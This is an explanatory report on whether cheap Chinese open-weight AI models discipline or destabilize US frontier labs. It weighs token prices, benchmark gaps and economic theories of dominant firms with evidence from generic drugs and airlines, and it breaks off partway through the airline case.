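# Do Cheap Open-Weight Models from Rival States Discipline or Destabilize Frontier AI Labs?

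## Open-weight models, frontier labs and the Chinese challengers

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer publishes its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and customers reach it only through an app or a paid connection. The strongest language models on sale are closed and come from three US companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frontier labs are companies like these that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from China, and their developers often charge much less. This competition may constrain what frontier labs charge and how they treat customers. It may also leave them with less money or time to make their models safe.

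### How developers train and sell a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, an algorithm runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts those numbers until the model is good at predicting what comes next, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens the behavior that scored well.

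The developer pays for training before the model earns anything. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) collects some estimates of this cost. Stanford's AI Index put the computing cost of training at about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the base model under its R1 system, plus about $294,000 for the reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, and outside analysts have disputed it, so the two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable.

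Running a finished model, called inference, costs money every time a customer uses it. Developers recover the costs of training and inference through subscriptions and charges for tokens, the word fragments that a model reads or writes. In July 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for Claude Fable 5. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI charged $3 and $15 for its rival model, Kimi K3.

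Token prices can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens to reach an answer. K3's prices were 50 to 60% of those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests models, found that K3 cost $0.94 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04. One reason is that K3 wrote about 130 million tokens over the full set of tests, which Taboga reports is roughly twice the median. Costs also differ among Chinese models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task on the same measure.

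### What publishing the weights transfers

A developer can publish a model's weights, the product of training, without disclosing the training data, code or development history. For this reason James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that people should not confuse open weights with open source, and that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

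A usable service also requires more than the weights. A customer who buys an AI coding assistant gets software that manages the model's work, tools such as a web browser, access to current information, enough chips to answer quickly, and a supplier who promises uptime and support. Taboga points out that publishing the weights transfers none of these. Moonshot itself stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of launching K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

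Publishing a model's weights transfers control from the developer to the people who use it. A company can run the weights on its own machines without sending any data to the developer, although risks in the weights themselves remain. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody, including the developer, can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Users can also remove its safeguards.

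Because copies of the weights are identical, many companies can sell access to the same model. If a hosting company rents a server for *r* dollars an hour and the server produces *q* million tokens in that hour, its computing cost is *r/q* dollars per million tokens. A hypothetical server that rents for $100 an hour and produces 50 million tokens in that time would cost $2 per million. The host did not pay to train the model, so its cost doesn't include training. If a host charges far above *r/q*, another can rent similar servers and undercut it. The price of serving an open model therefore depends mainly on the cost of renting chips, whereas the seller of a closed model can set the price itself.

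But a licence can restrict commercial hosting, and the largest models need a great deal of equipment. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, many times what a single AI chip holds. A mixture-of-experts design reduces computation by activating only a small part of the model for each token (37 billion of 671 billion parameters in DeepSeek R1), but the host must still store the whole model. Most customers of the largest open models therefore buy from specialist hosts. One of these, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

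### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek is an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund. In October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion with backing from the internet company Tencent, according to press reports collected in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (also known by its older name, Zhipu) makes the GLM series, MiniMax makes the M series, and Alibaba, the retail and cloud computing conglomerate, makes Qwen.

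These companies compete with one another as well as with the US labs. Between the market close on 15 July 2026 and the close on 17 July, around the launch of K3, shares in Zhipu fell 35%, shares in MiniMax 17% and shares in Alibaba less than 1%. Taboga warns that other news was moving markets that week, but the differences fit the companies' positions. Zhipu and MiniMax depend on selling models, whereas Alibaba has a cloud business and millions of existing customers.

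Their costs appear to be lower too. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) reports estimates from the bank UBS that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones. UBS also estimates that their token prices are 10 to 20% of foreign prices, with gross margins of 20 to 40%. If that is right, the companies generally charge more than it costs to serve customers, though gross margins do not show whether they recover the cost of training.

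### Why they publish weights

The explanations come mostly from outside observers. Moonshot, for example, did not respond when Scientific American asked for comment.

Nathan Lambert, who formerly built open models at the research institute Ai2 and now writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks most Chinese labs want to build the best model possible, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. In his view, they published weights at first because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from developers around San Francisco.

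Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that US export controls on chips do not fully explain why Chinese labs release open-weight models, but make doing so more attractive. The controls have restricted the labs' access to advanced processors since 2022, and a lab that cannot serve everyone who wants its model can let foreign hosts run it on their own hardware. The developer still earns money from its own subscriptions and token sales.

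Industrial policy is a third explanation, but it may explain why Chinese labs continue to release open weights better than why they began. President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, when DeepSeek had already been publishing weights for more than two years. Lambert knew of no earlier public comment on open-source AI by a senior Chinese leader. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) presents the releases as a way to bring affordable AI to poorer countries. Lambert suspects that officials want wide distribution first and profits later, as with cars and solar panels. State funds and computing vouchers lower the labs' costs, but Taboga cautions against treating any particular low price as a subsidy.

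Trust is the least documented of the reasons. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence, which deters many foreign customers from sending data to a Chinese provider. Customers can remove part of that worry by running the weights on their own servers, and People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) recommends local deployment to users with strict privacy requirements. Developers probably value this advantage, but that does not show that it drove their decision.

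Alibaba is a partial test of these explanations. It has its own cloud business, so it had less need of other companies' servers, and for years it sold its largest models only through that cloud. In July 2026, days after K3 appeared, it announced that it would publish Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Openness looks like a commercial choice that each company revisits, and a lab with enough chips and customers of its own might well keep its models closed.

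### How far behind the frontier they are

Analysts measure the gap between open and closed models either in time or in points on a test. To measure it in time, they count back to the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. Measured in points, the gap was nine, because the best closed model on sale that June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

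The gap between open-weight and frontier models on general tests has held at three to four months. *Open-weight models*, a page of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

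The lag is longer in hacking ability, one of the capabilities that most concern safety researchers. In mid-October, Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months. Both measurements predate Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. Moonshot says it removed hacking material from that model's training data, but the model still solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 33% for K3.

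The gap between the best open models and the leading model looked small until Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index. The best open models trailed the leader by six points in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and by three on the last version of the index before October. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version, on which K3.1 Pro scored 46 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best downloadable models scored 32. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, which cut the gap from 26 points to 12. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points on 4 December.

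The jump from three points to twelve suggests that the older tests made open models look better than they were. Questions from public benchmarks can end up in training data, and 60% of the new index is based on private questions or answers. *How far behind are open models*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. But the new index also contains different and harder tasks, so leaked questions may not explain the whole change. Cloutier and colleagues add that each benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a fixed set of tests misjudges the gap over time. No public index covers models that a lab has built but not released.

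For many buyers the same figures exaggerate the gap. An average hides large differences between tasks. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, but scored 37% to Opus 5.5's 68% on a set of very hard academic questions. The headline comparison also uses Opus 5.5 at its most expensive setting, about $10 per task. At its lowest setting, which costs about a tenth as much, it scores 35. Much office work does not need the best model, and a gap of twelve points matters little for a task like sorting invoices. One investor told Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, though this is a guess from someone with money in the industry.

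### The releases in order

| Announced | Model and developer | Parameters | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | Set off price cuts among Chinese providers |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Roughly equal to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, at a far lower price |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | Best open-weight model before K3 |
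| 16 July 2026; weights 27 July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | Third on the Artificial Analysis index, at prices close to the frontier's |
| 23 October 2026; weights 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | K3 with much more reinforcement learning; best open-weight model as of early December |

With both Kimi models, Moonshot sold access for 11 or 12 days before other companies could host them.

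### Two separate questions

One question is whether a cheap substitute holds down the frontier labs' prices or makes them offer better terms on things like usage limits and contracts. The other is whether the labs spend less on safety or release models sooner because a rival is three months behind.

Cheap open-weight models from rival states can both discipline and destabilize frontier labs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab charges $10 for a unit of work that costs $4 to serve, and spends $1 of the remaining $6 on safety research. A comparable open model appears, and the lab cuts its price to $6. Customers save $4 per unit, but the lab's margin falls from $6 to $2, so it must triple its sales or cut spending. It won't necessarily cut safety research first, but the same price cut that saves customers money puts pressure on the safety budget.

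The effect on the pace of development is harder to predict. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Lambert agrees as far as the frontier labs' finances go, because lower margins leave the labs less profit to reinvest and make investors less willing to fund them. But a close follower could also speed development up. A lab with a 93-day lead would lose nearly all of it by spending three months on extra safety tests, so it may skip them.

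## How cheap rivals can limit a dominant firm in theory

A cheap rival can restrain a dominant firm by taking its customers. Even a rival that sells almost nothing can do so if customers use its offer to negotiate a discount. Under other conditions, the dominant firm instead gives up on customers who care about price and charges the rest more. Economists have theories for all of these cases, but the best-known term in the field, countervailing power, fits a foreign competitor badly.

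### Galbraith's countervailing power

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined the term "countervailing power" in *American Capitalism* (1952), and *The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith, 2001) reprints the chapter that defines it. Economists had long relied on sellers to restrain one another. A textile maker who overcharged would lose customers to rivals, and high profits would attract new firms. By 1952 a few large companies dominated many American industries. They had an unspoken understanding not to cut prices, and newcomers found it hard to get in. Yet these companies did not seem to be exploiting the public as badly as the theory implied. Galbraith concluded that a different restraint had appeared, "not on the same side of the market but on the opposite side", among the companies' customers and suppliers.

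Galbraith's clearest case was labour, since workers are suppliers to a company. In the early 1920s the US steel industry still had a twelve-hour day and a 72-hour week, and a steelworker who thought the pay too low usually could not move. Steelworkers eventually formed a union that could claim a share of the companies' profits. Galbraith argued that a firm's monopoly profits give the people it deals with a reason to organise, to protect themselves and to get some of the money. He thought this explained why the strongest American unions were in industries with strong corporations, such as cars, rubber and steel, while agriculture had no union of any consequence.

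Large chain stores did something similar for consumers. A chain had to keep its prices down or lose business to other shops, so it pressed manufacturers for discounts. It could give one manufacturer all its orders in return for a lower price, or keep several uncertain about which would get the next order. Galbraith thought that keeping suppliers uncertain was the more important tactic in practice, but that the "ultimate sanction" was for the chain to develop its own source of supply, as Sears and the food chains did.

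On Galbraith's definition, a Chinese company that sells a cheap AI model is a competitor to the frontier labs rather than a countervailing power, because it offers their customers a substitute from the same side of the market. The firms that could exercise countervailing power over OpenAI or Anthropic are their large corporate customers, as well as cloud companies and chipmakers.

But publishing a model's weights gives some of those customers more bargaining power. A software company that wanted its own source of supply once had to train a model, but now it can download one and rent servers. By releasing its weights, the Chinese developer competes with the dominant firm and also lets more buyers use Galbraith's ultimate sanction, which is to supply themselves.

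Galbraith also described cases where buyers fail to gain power, and two of them resemble the AI market. Car and oil companies protected themselves by controlling distribution all the way to the consumer, much as frontier labs now sell subscriptions to their own apps. Strong buyers also lose power when demand exceeds supply, because the seller can sell to someone else, as a frontier lab can when it has too few chips to meet demand.

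### Stigler's objection and what economists kept

George Stigler attacked the idea in *The Economist Plays with Blocs* (1954). His main objection was that Galbraith had not explained why bargaining between a few big sellers and a few big buyers should eliminate monopoly profits, when it might only divide them differently. Suppose a manufacturer makes a product for $10 and sells it for $30 to a chain, which charges shoppers $50. If the chain becomes strong enough to bargain the price down to $20, it earns $10 more on each sale, but shoppers still pay $50 unless something forces the chain to charge less.

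Galbraith's partial answer was that almost anyone with a little capital could open a shop, so retailers had to pass on their savings. Later work suggests that he was right that competition was necessary, but too confident that retailers would face it. In the formal model in *Dominant Retailers and the Countervailing-Power Hypothesis* (Chen, 2003), a dominant retailer with more power over its suppliers could lower prices for shoppers, but competition from smaller retailers was crucial to that result.

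US health insurance shows what can happen without enough competition among buyers. Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, cites several studies in which concentrated insurers paid hospitals less, and others in which patients' premiums still rose. Alexander wrote the paper for the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group that opposes exemptions allowing firms to bargain jointly, but the evidence supports Stigler's point. Alexander adds that a powerful seller and a powerful buyer may both do best by keeping the final price high and sharing the profit.

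Economists kept the observation that large buyers often pay less. *Countervailing Power* (Snyder 2008) surveys their explanations. Some are mundane, such as the lower cost of delivering to one warehouse. Others are strategic: a large buyer can more credibly threaten to make the product itself, and a very large order tempts a supplier to break an unspoken agreement to keep prices up. Studies of pharmaceuticals and hospital services found that large buyers got discounts from competing suppliers but not from a monopolist. This is hard to reconcile with Galbraith's view that strong buyers had largely replaced competition, since the buyers' strength in these studies depended on competition among suppliers.

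Stigler's objection is weaker against open-weight models than against chain stores. It applies when buyers gain leverage by becoming few and large, because buyers in that position can also keep what they save. A cheap open model gives leverage to many buyers, including ones that compete with each other. If ten companies sell rival coding assistants and all ten get a discount from a frontier lab, competition should push them to pass much of it on to users.

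### How a rival strengthens a buyer in negotiations

Alexander quotes the legal scholar Scott Hemphill and the economist Nancy Rose on the principle behind most models of bargaining, that the price depends partly on how bad an outside option each side can leave the other with if talks fail. An outside option is what a party would fall back on, such as another supplier.

Suppose a company is negotiating with a frontier lab over a unit of work. The work is worth *v* to the company and costs the lab *c* to do. If they agree on a price *p*, the company gains *v − p* and the lab gains *p − c*. If they fail to agree, the company falls back on an alternative worth *u*, and the lab gets nothing. Agreement therefore makes the two of them better off by *v − c − u* in total. Let *f* be the lab's bargaining weight, meaning the fraction of this gain that it captures. The lab's profit is then *f*(*v −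 c − u*), and the price is

*p = c + f(v − c − u)*

Take *v* = 50, *c* = 10 and *f* = 0.5, in dollars. A company with no alternative (*u* = 0) pays $30. Suppose a Chinese developer then publishes a model that does the same work less well. The company would get $32 of value from it, and would pay $7 to run it and $5 to switch, so *u* rises to 20 and the lab's price falls to $20. The company stays with the lab and saves $10 on every unit. The rival sells nothing, so its market share understates its influence.

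The same formula covers a seller that posts a price and refuses to negotiate. Then *f* is 1, and the price is *v − u*, the most the customer would pay before leaving. It falls from $50 to $30 when the open model appears. The lab can set this price only if it knows roughly what its customers' alternatives are worth, and one list price has to apply to customers whose alternatives differ widely.

The outside option must be believable. If switching cost $25 instead of $5, *u* would be zero and the price would go back to $30. Switching costs include testing the new model, rewriting instructions that worked with the old one, and getting legal approval. A company that has already run an open model on part of its work has paid some of these costs, so its threat to switch is more believable than that of a company that has not tried one.

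Large companies are better placed to run the largest open models, which need terabytes of memory, because they can spread the cost of equipment and staff over more work. Smaller companies can use a specialist host, but many of these companies buy at list price without negotiating. Galbraith thought that manufacturers who gave way to a large customer often had to concede something to smaller ones too, to avoid depending entirely on the large one. But this isn't guaranteed, and a lab can keep its discounts private.

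Shortages strengthen the lab's bargaining position. Suppose it is short of chips and could sell the same capacity to another customer for $10 above cost. With *u* still at 20, the gain from agreement shrinks from $20 to $10. The lab gets half of that gain plus the $10 it could earn elsewhere, so the price rises from $20 to $25. This example illustrates Galbraith's warning about excess demand.

### How a competitive fringe limits the markup

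A rival that does win customers restrains a dominant firm more directly. The standard model has one dominant firm and a competitive fringe of smaller suppliers, each of which takes the market price as given and sells as much as is profitable at that price. Hosting companies that serve open-weight models fit this description fairly well, because they all offer copies of the same models.

Economists usually measure market power with the Lerner index, *L = (p − c)/p*, the fraction of the price *p* that is markup over *c*, the cost of one more unit. Weisman (2011), in *Effective Market Shares and Antitrust*, credits Saving with pioneering the version for a dominant firm with a fringe of smaller rivals, and Landes and Posner with popularizing it. That version uses the dominant firm's share of sales, *s*, and two elasticities. The elasticity of market demand, *e*, is the percentage by which total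 purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of fringe supply, *h*, is the percentage by which the fringe's sales rise after the same increase.

Suppose the market buys 100 units and the dominant firm sells 60 of them, so *s* = 0.6. If the price rises by 1%, customers buy 1.2% less (*e* = 1.2), or 1.2 fewer units, and the fringe sells 1% more (*h* = 1), or 0.4 more units. The dominant firm loses both amounts, 1.6 units out of 60, or about 2.7% of its sales. In general, a 1% price rise loses it (*e* + (1 − *s*)*h*)/*s* percent of its sales.

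A price rise brings in more money on the units the firm still sells and loses the margin on the units it no longer sells. A 1% rise adds 1% of the price to each remaining sale. Each 1% of sales lost costs the firm *L* percent of its revenue. At the most profitable price the two effects cancel, so *L* equals one divided by the percentage of sales lost:

*L = s / (e + (1 − s)h)*

With the figures above, *L* is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. If the fringe responds five times as strongly (*h* = 5) and the firm's share stays at 0.6, *L* is 0.6/3.2, or about 0.19. If the firm's cost is $4 a unit, its price falls from $6.40 to $4.92.

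That calculation exaggerates the effect, because the firm's share would not stay at 0.6. When the dominant firm cuts its price, some fringe suppliers leave the market and their customers return to the dominant firm. Suppose that the more responsive fringe would still sell 40 units out of 100 at $6.40, and that both elasticities are constant. The dominant firm's most profitable price is then about $5.88, where its share has risen to roughly 0.76 and *L* is about 0.32. A responsive fringe still lowers the price, but in this example by 52 cents instead of $1.48. Market share is therefore a poor guide to how much rivals discipline the dominant firm here too, because the firm gains share by cutting its price.

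For open-weight models, *h* depends mostly on chips, because hosts can copy published weights for almost nothing but need computing time for each extra token. If hosts can rent as many servers as they like at the going rate, a small rise in token prices brings in a great deal of new supply, so *h* is very high. If nobody has spare servers, higher token prices just push up the rent. If a shortage doubles the rent, a host whose computing cost $2 per million tokens has to pay $4, and a frontier lab can raise its price without losing much business to that host.

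Free weights therefore raise *h* only as far as there are chips to run them. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers within days of launching K3, so its own supply could hardly respond to higher prices in the short run. Other hosts could add to the supply once they had the weights. This limit should ease as companies build more data centres, although frontier labs are competing for the same chips.

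The model also assumes that the fringe sells the same product as the dominant firm. Customers who need the best AI model available will not accept a weaker one at any price, so the relevant *h* for their work is close to zero. It may be large for tasks that both AI models do well. A lab can therefore have little market power over invoice processing but a great deal over difficult research.

### Limit pricing and contestable markets

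The bargaining and fringe models assume that the rival is already in the market. An incumbent might also cut its price in advance to keep a rival from entering, which economists call limit pricing. If an entrant must spend $300 million on a model, has running costs of $5 a unit, and expects to sell 100 million units, it needs a price of $8 to break even. An incumbent that could otherwise charge $10 may prefer to charge just under $8 and keep the market to itself.

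Open weights change this calculation for hosts, which do not pay for training. If a host has the same running costs and spends only $20 million to set up its service, it breaks even at $5.20 per unit over the same 100 million units. To keep hosts out, the incumbent would have to charge less than that, and it may earn more by letting them in.

Economists noticed early on that limit pricing also has a weakness. An entrant cares about the price it will face after it enters, and an incumbent can change its price at any time, so a low price today may not deter entry. In *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (1982), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave one reason it might. An entrant may not know the incumbent's costs, and a low price can be a sign that they are low, which would make the incumbent a hard competitor to beat.

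A frontier lab can't take downloaded weights out of use by cutting its prices. Lower prices could still discourage hosts from buying servers, or customers from adapting their software to an open model. They might also discourage the open model's developer from training the next one, though only if the developer is mainly after profit. A Chinese lab that publishes weights to win users and attention, or with state encouragement, may keep releasing models at prices that would stop an ordinary business.

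*Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982), by William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig, argues that even a single seller may have to charge no more than its costs if other firms can enter and leave freely. A newcomer could undercut any higher price, collect the profit and leave. To do this, it needs access to the same technology, must be able to recover its investment when it leaves, and has to make its money before the incumbent cuts prices. Airlines were an early test case, because a plane can move to another route.

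Hosting an open model comes close to meeting the first two conditions, because every host has the same weights, rented servers can switch to other work, and a host that leaves the market loses little. Training a frontier model does not meet them, because a developer whose model fails to sell can't recover the money spent on training. The last condition is doubtful in both cases, since a lab can change its token prices overnight. The theory therefore suggests that the price of running a given open model should stay near the cost of the computing, even if only one or two companies offer it. This puts price pressure on a frontier lab only for work that the open model can also do.

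### When the incumbent keeps its price or raises it

An incumbent facing a cheap rival doesn't have to compete for every customer. Suppose it has 100 customers, each of whom costs $4 to serve. Sixty would pay up to $10 and would accept a cheaper substitute. The other forty need this particular product and would pay up to $16. If the incumbent has to charge everyone the same price, its best choice is $10, which yields a profit of $600. Charging $16 would lose the sixty and yield only $480.

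Now a rival offers the sixty an equally good substitute for $5. To keep them, the incumbent would have to match that price, which would cut its profit to $100. It does better to let them go and raise its price to $16, which yields a profit of $480 from the forty who remain. The rival's entry has raised the incumbent's price by 60%. Economists who study prescription drugs call this the generic competition paradox.

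A weaker rival would have had the opposite effect. If it had charged $9, the incumbent could have matched that price and earned $500, more than the $480 from selling only to its loyal customers. The incumbent matches the rival's price down to $8.80, and below that it serves only those customers. A cheaper open model will therefore not necessarily discipline a frontier lab more than an expensive one.

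Customers as a group may still gain from the retreat. In this example, the sixty save $5 each, or $300 in total, and the forty pay $6 more each, or $240 in total. The average price across all 100 customers falls from $10 to $9.40, even though the incumbent's price has risen. But the customers who lose are those who most need the strongest model.

The incumbent can often do better by selling two products. If it offers the sixty a basic version at $5, which also costs $4 to supply, and keeps the full version at $16, its profit is $540. This works as long as the forty still buy the full version. Frontier labs can do this easily because they already sell models of several sizes and let customers choose how much computing a model spends on a task. Prices for the smaller models could then fall sharply while the price of the strongest one stayed the same.

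The choice between keeping customers and letting them go also depends on how hard it is for them to leave later. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a two-period theoretical model. A developer sells a company access to its AI model, which the company uses to build an application, and a competing developer arrives in the second period. The more the company uses the first AI model, the better it learns to adapt it to its product. The first developer chooses its fee and how open to be, for example how much documentation and how many tools it publishes. Openness helps the customer now but also makes a rival's AI model easier to adopt.

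The developer's best strategy in this model depends on how strongly experience with the product ties the customer to it. If the tie is weak, the developer expects to lose the customer anyway, so it publishes everything useful and charges a high fee while it can. The paper calls this strategy Harvest. If the tie is moderate, the developer charges a high fee and is less open, which makes switching harder (Defend). If the tie is strong, it charges a low fee at first, so that the customer uses the model heavily and becomes reluctant to leave (Dominate). The threat of entry can therefore lead to low or high prices, and can lead the developer to share less with its customers.

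Xu and colleagues also consider experience that customers can carry over to another model. This makes customers harder to retain, which presumably weakens the case for a low introductory fee. Their theoretical model holds the quality of the developers' basic models fixed, which is an important limitation because in practice a lab can also win back a customer with a better model a few months later.

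### What each theory predicts

The theories differ in what they predict for prices and for customers' behaviour.

| Theory | Frontier labs' prices | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Better bargaining position | Private discounts, largest for buyers who could really switch; list prices may not move | Few switch |
| Competitive fringe | Fall on tasks that open models do well, and fall less when chips are scarce | Some move to hosts, though price cuts win some back |
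| Limit pricing | Fall before a rival arrives or before hosts expand | Few switch, and hosts invest less |
| Contestable market | Close to the cost of hosting for tasks that an open model can do, however little hosts sell | Few need to switch |
| Retreat to loyal buyers | Hold or rise for the strongest models; may fall for smaller ones | Price-sensitive buyers leave or take the cheaper version |

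A fall in token prices does not by itself support any of these. If better chips and software halve a lab's cost from $4 to $2 a unit and *L* stays at 0.375, its price falls from $6.40 to $3.20 but its market power is unchanged. Outsiders can see prices but not costs, so they need some other way to separate the effect of competition from that of ordinary technical progress.

Comparing price changes across tasks is one way to separate the effect of competition from open models from that of cheaper computing. Cheaper computing should lower the price of all kinds of work, whereas competition from open models should mainly lower it for work those models can do. The best open model is close to the frontier in some kinds of coding but far behind on very hard academic questions. If the price of routine coding fell much faster than the price of work at the frontier, competition from open models would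 be a plausible reason. The comparison is imperfect because the US labs also compete with one another, perhaps hardest on the same tasks.

The timing of price cuts offers another check, because Moonshot released the weights of its recent Kimi models 11 or 12 days after announcing them. If the number of hosts and their chips matters most, frontier labs would have most reason to cut prices after the weights came out. If buyers' bargaining position matters most, discounts could begin at the announcement, since a customer who expects the weights in two weeks already has a reason to hold out for a better offer. But labs can also anticipate the release, so they might cut prices early in either case.

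The bargaining theory and the theory that the lab retreats to loyal buyers are the hardest to tell apart from public information, because under both, the list price of the strongest model may not change after a cheap rival appears. If customers are bargaining well, large contracts should get cheaper while the lab keeps its customers. If the lab has retreated, price-sensitive customers should be buying elsewhere or using its smaller models, and its remaining customers should be getting no better terms than before.

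## What happened to prices when cheap rivals entered other industries

US airlines cut fares on some routes before Southwest, a low-cost airline, had flown them. Makers of brand-name drugs often kept raising list prices after cheap copies had taken most of their sales. Two other cases also bear on AI: hospitals and drugstores buying antibiotics, and companies whose software competed with free programs. Each case tests a different theory of how a cheap rival limits a dominant firm.

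### Brand-name drugs after generic entry

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug, and other companies can sell it once the brand loses its patent protection. Few did so in the US before 1984, because the regulator often made them repeat many of the tests the brand's maker had already done. A law passed that year required them only to show that the two versions were bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs them in the same way. Generics filled 18.6% of US retail prescriptions in 1984 and 74.5% in 2009, according to Berndt and Aitken's *Brand Loyalty, Generic Entry and Price Competition in Pharmaceuticals*. ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department, puts the figure for 2022 at 91%.

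Drug patents expire on dates that have little to do with the state of the market, so the effect of entry is easier than usual to separate from other causes. Grabowski and Vernon (1992), in *Brand Loyalty, Entry, and Price Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, followed 18 drugs, mostly from 1984 to 1988, and found that brands generally kept raising their prices after much cheaper generics arrived. Frank and Salkever (1997), in *Generic Entry and the Pricing of Pharmaceuticals*, studied 32 drugs that lost their patents in the early to mid-1980s. Brand prices again rose after entry, while generic prices fell steeply. An earlier version of their study estimated that each additional generic maker cut the generic price by 5.6 to 7.2%.

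A firm that raises its brand's price as cheap copies arrive is retreating to loyal buyers, the strategy described earlier. These early studies are the best evidence that firms do this.

Later studies differ on how general the pattern is. *The Regulation of Prescription Drug Competition and Market Responses* (Aitken, Berndt and colleagues, 2018) examined six drugs that first faced generics between 2009 and 2013, including the cholesterol drug Lipitor. The brands kept raising their prices even as patients moved quickly to the generics. But *The 'Generic Competition Paradox' Revisited* (Saha and Xu, 2021) lists several studies in which brand prices stayed flat or fell. The results differ partly because studies measure different prices. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2011 that brands' wholesale prices ended up 4 to 11% lower after generics entered, while their retail prices rose as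 fast as before.

Saha and Xu also ran their own test on 78 brand-name drugs between January 2009 and March 2020. After adjusting for inflation in drug prices, they report that brands raised prices by 6.0% a year before generics entered and lowered them by 1.3% a year afterwards. Their model allows for the size of the brand's market, the number of generic makers and whether the brand's own company sells a generic, and the 1.3% fall strictly describes a drug for which all three are zero. Their simpler model, without those adjustments, implies rises of about 6.6% a year before entry and 1.9% after. Brands therefore raised prices much more slowly once generics entered, but the average brand probably did not cut its price. These are list prices, which leave out the rebates that manufacturers give to large buyers.

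Patients who switched to generic drugs saved a lot of money if enough companies sold them. ASPE finds that prices fall by about 20% in markets with around three competitors. In markets with ten or more, prices are 70 to 80% below the pre-generic price three years after the first generic arrives. A single generic may be only slightly cheaper than the brand. In August 2006, Apotex launched a generic version of the blood thinner Plavix before the courts had settled a patent dispute. It was the brand's only rival, and Aitken and colleagues report that it sold for about 87% of the brand's price.

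If AI follows the same course, the strongest closed models could hold or even raise their prices while open-weight models become very cheap. Open-weight prices would fall furthest once many hosts offered the same model. A model that only its developer can serve, or that few hosts can afford to run, might sell at a modest discount, as Apotex's copy did.

Many drug companies also license an "authorised generic", a cheaper version of their own drug without the brand name. In Saha and Xu's data, 45 of the 78 drugs had one. After generics entered, the price of those branded drugs rose almost three percentage points a year faster than the price of the others. Selling smaller models could similarly help a lab keep the price of its best model high.

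The comparison with drugs is loose. A generic is chemically the same as the brand, while an open-weight model is a different and usually weaker product than the closed model it competes with, so AI customers have a better reason than patients had to stay with the expensive version. However, a company that buys millions of tokens can test whether the cheap model is good enough for its needs, which few patients can do with a pill.

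### Airlines when Southwest could enter a route

*How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (2008), by Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, uses Southwest Airlines to study how a rival can affect a market before it sells anything there. Southwest usually opens at a new airport with flights to a few cities and adds more over the following months and years. If it already flies from airport A and then opens at airport B, the other airlines flying between A and B can see that Southwest may well start flying that route soon.

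Goolsbee and Syverson used a large sample of US airline tickets from 1993 to 2004 to compare incumbents' fares before and after Southwest became a potential competitor on their routes. They accounted for lasting differences between routes and for changes that affected all of an airline's fares at once. Incumbents cut their fares significantly before Southwest began flying a route, and more than half of its total effect on their fares came during that period.

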